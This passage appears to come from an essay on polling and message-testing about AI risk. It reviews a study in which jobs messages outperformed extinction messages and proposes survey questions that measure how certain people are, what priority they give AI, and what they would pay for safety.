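Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested which messages about AI would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes, and showed them to 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Each person answered 15 questions, and in each one saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling.

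Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction came in the middle, and those about inequality and mental health did worse. Extinction came last overall and was the worst or second-worst theme in most groups.

The researchers, who work for organisations that want to mobilise the public on AI, suggest three psychological reasons: people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage less with dangers they can't relate to their own lives. A simpler explanation is that most people think extinction is unlikely, so they have little reason to sign a petition about it. The test can't distinguish between these explanations, because it didn't measure how likely people thought each danger was.

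The method also measures only relative appeal. One of the four messages on the screen has to be the least compelling even if all four would move the reader, so extinction could come last and still persuade many people. Each theme also had only three messages, so a single unpopular one, about an AI therapist, pulled down the average for mental health. And choosing a compelling message takes little commitment. In focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the risk to political action, because many thought it was up to them to retrain.

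### Questions that measure strength

Certainty, priority and willingness to pay are separate aspects of strength, and a pollster needs a different question for each.

To measure certainty, the pollster can follow the harm question with "How sure are you of that answer?" Kestin and Soares asked about confidence separately from probability, and both rose after the talk. The pollster could then publish the harm ratio among people who are very sure next to the ratio for everyone. Asking the same people again months later would show whether those who said they were very sure kept their answers.

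The best way to measure how much priority people give AI is to ask an open question first ("What is the most important problem facing the country?") and then have them rank a fixed list of problems that includes AI. The open question shows whether AI comes to mind unprompted. The ranking shows whether AI is just below the top or near the bottom, which a question that asks only for the top two problems can't show.

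Willingness to accept a downside is the hardest to measure, because respondents have to see it as a downside. In a September Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% were opposed. In the same poll, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until its safety could be evaluated, and 47% wanted them to slow down. At least 63% of the sample must therefore have supported the standards and also wanted development to slow or stop, so they would have seen the slowdown as a benefit.

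A better question would name a price that nearly everyone dislikes, such as $5 more a month on household bills. The pollster could randomly assign groups prices of $5, $20 and $50 and see how quickly support falls. People tend to promise more in surveys than they would pay, so the dollar figures would probably be too high. They would still be useful for comparison with optimists if the pollster asked optimists a matching question, such as how much they would pay to keep their access to AI.
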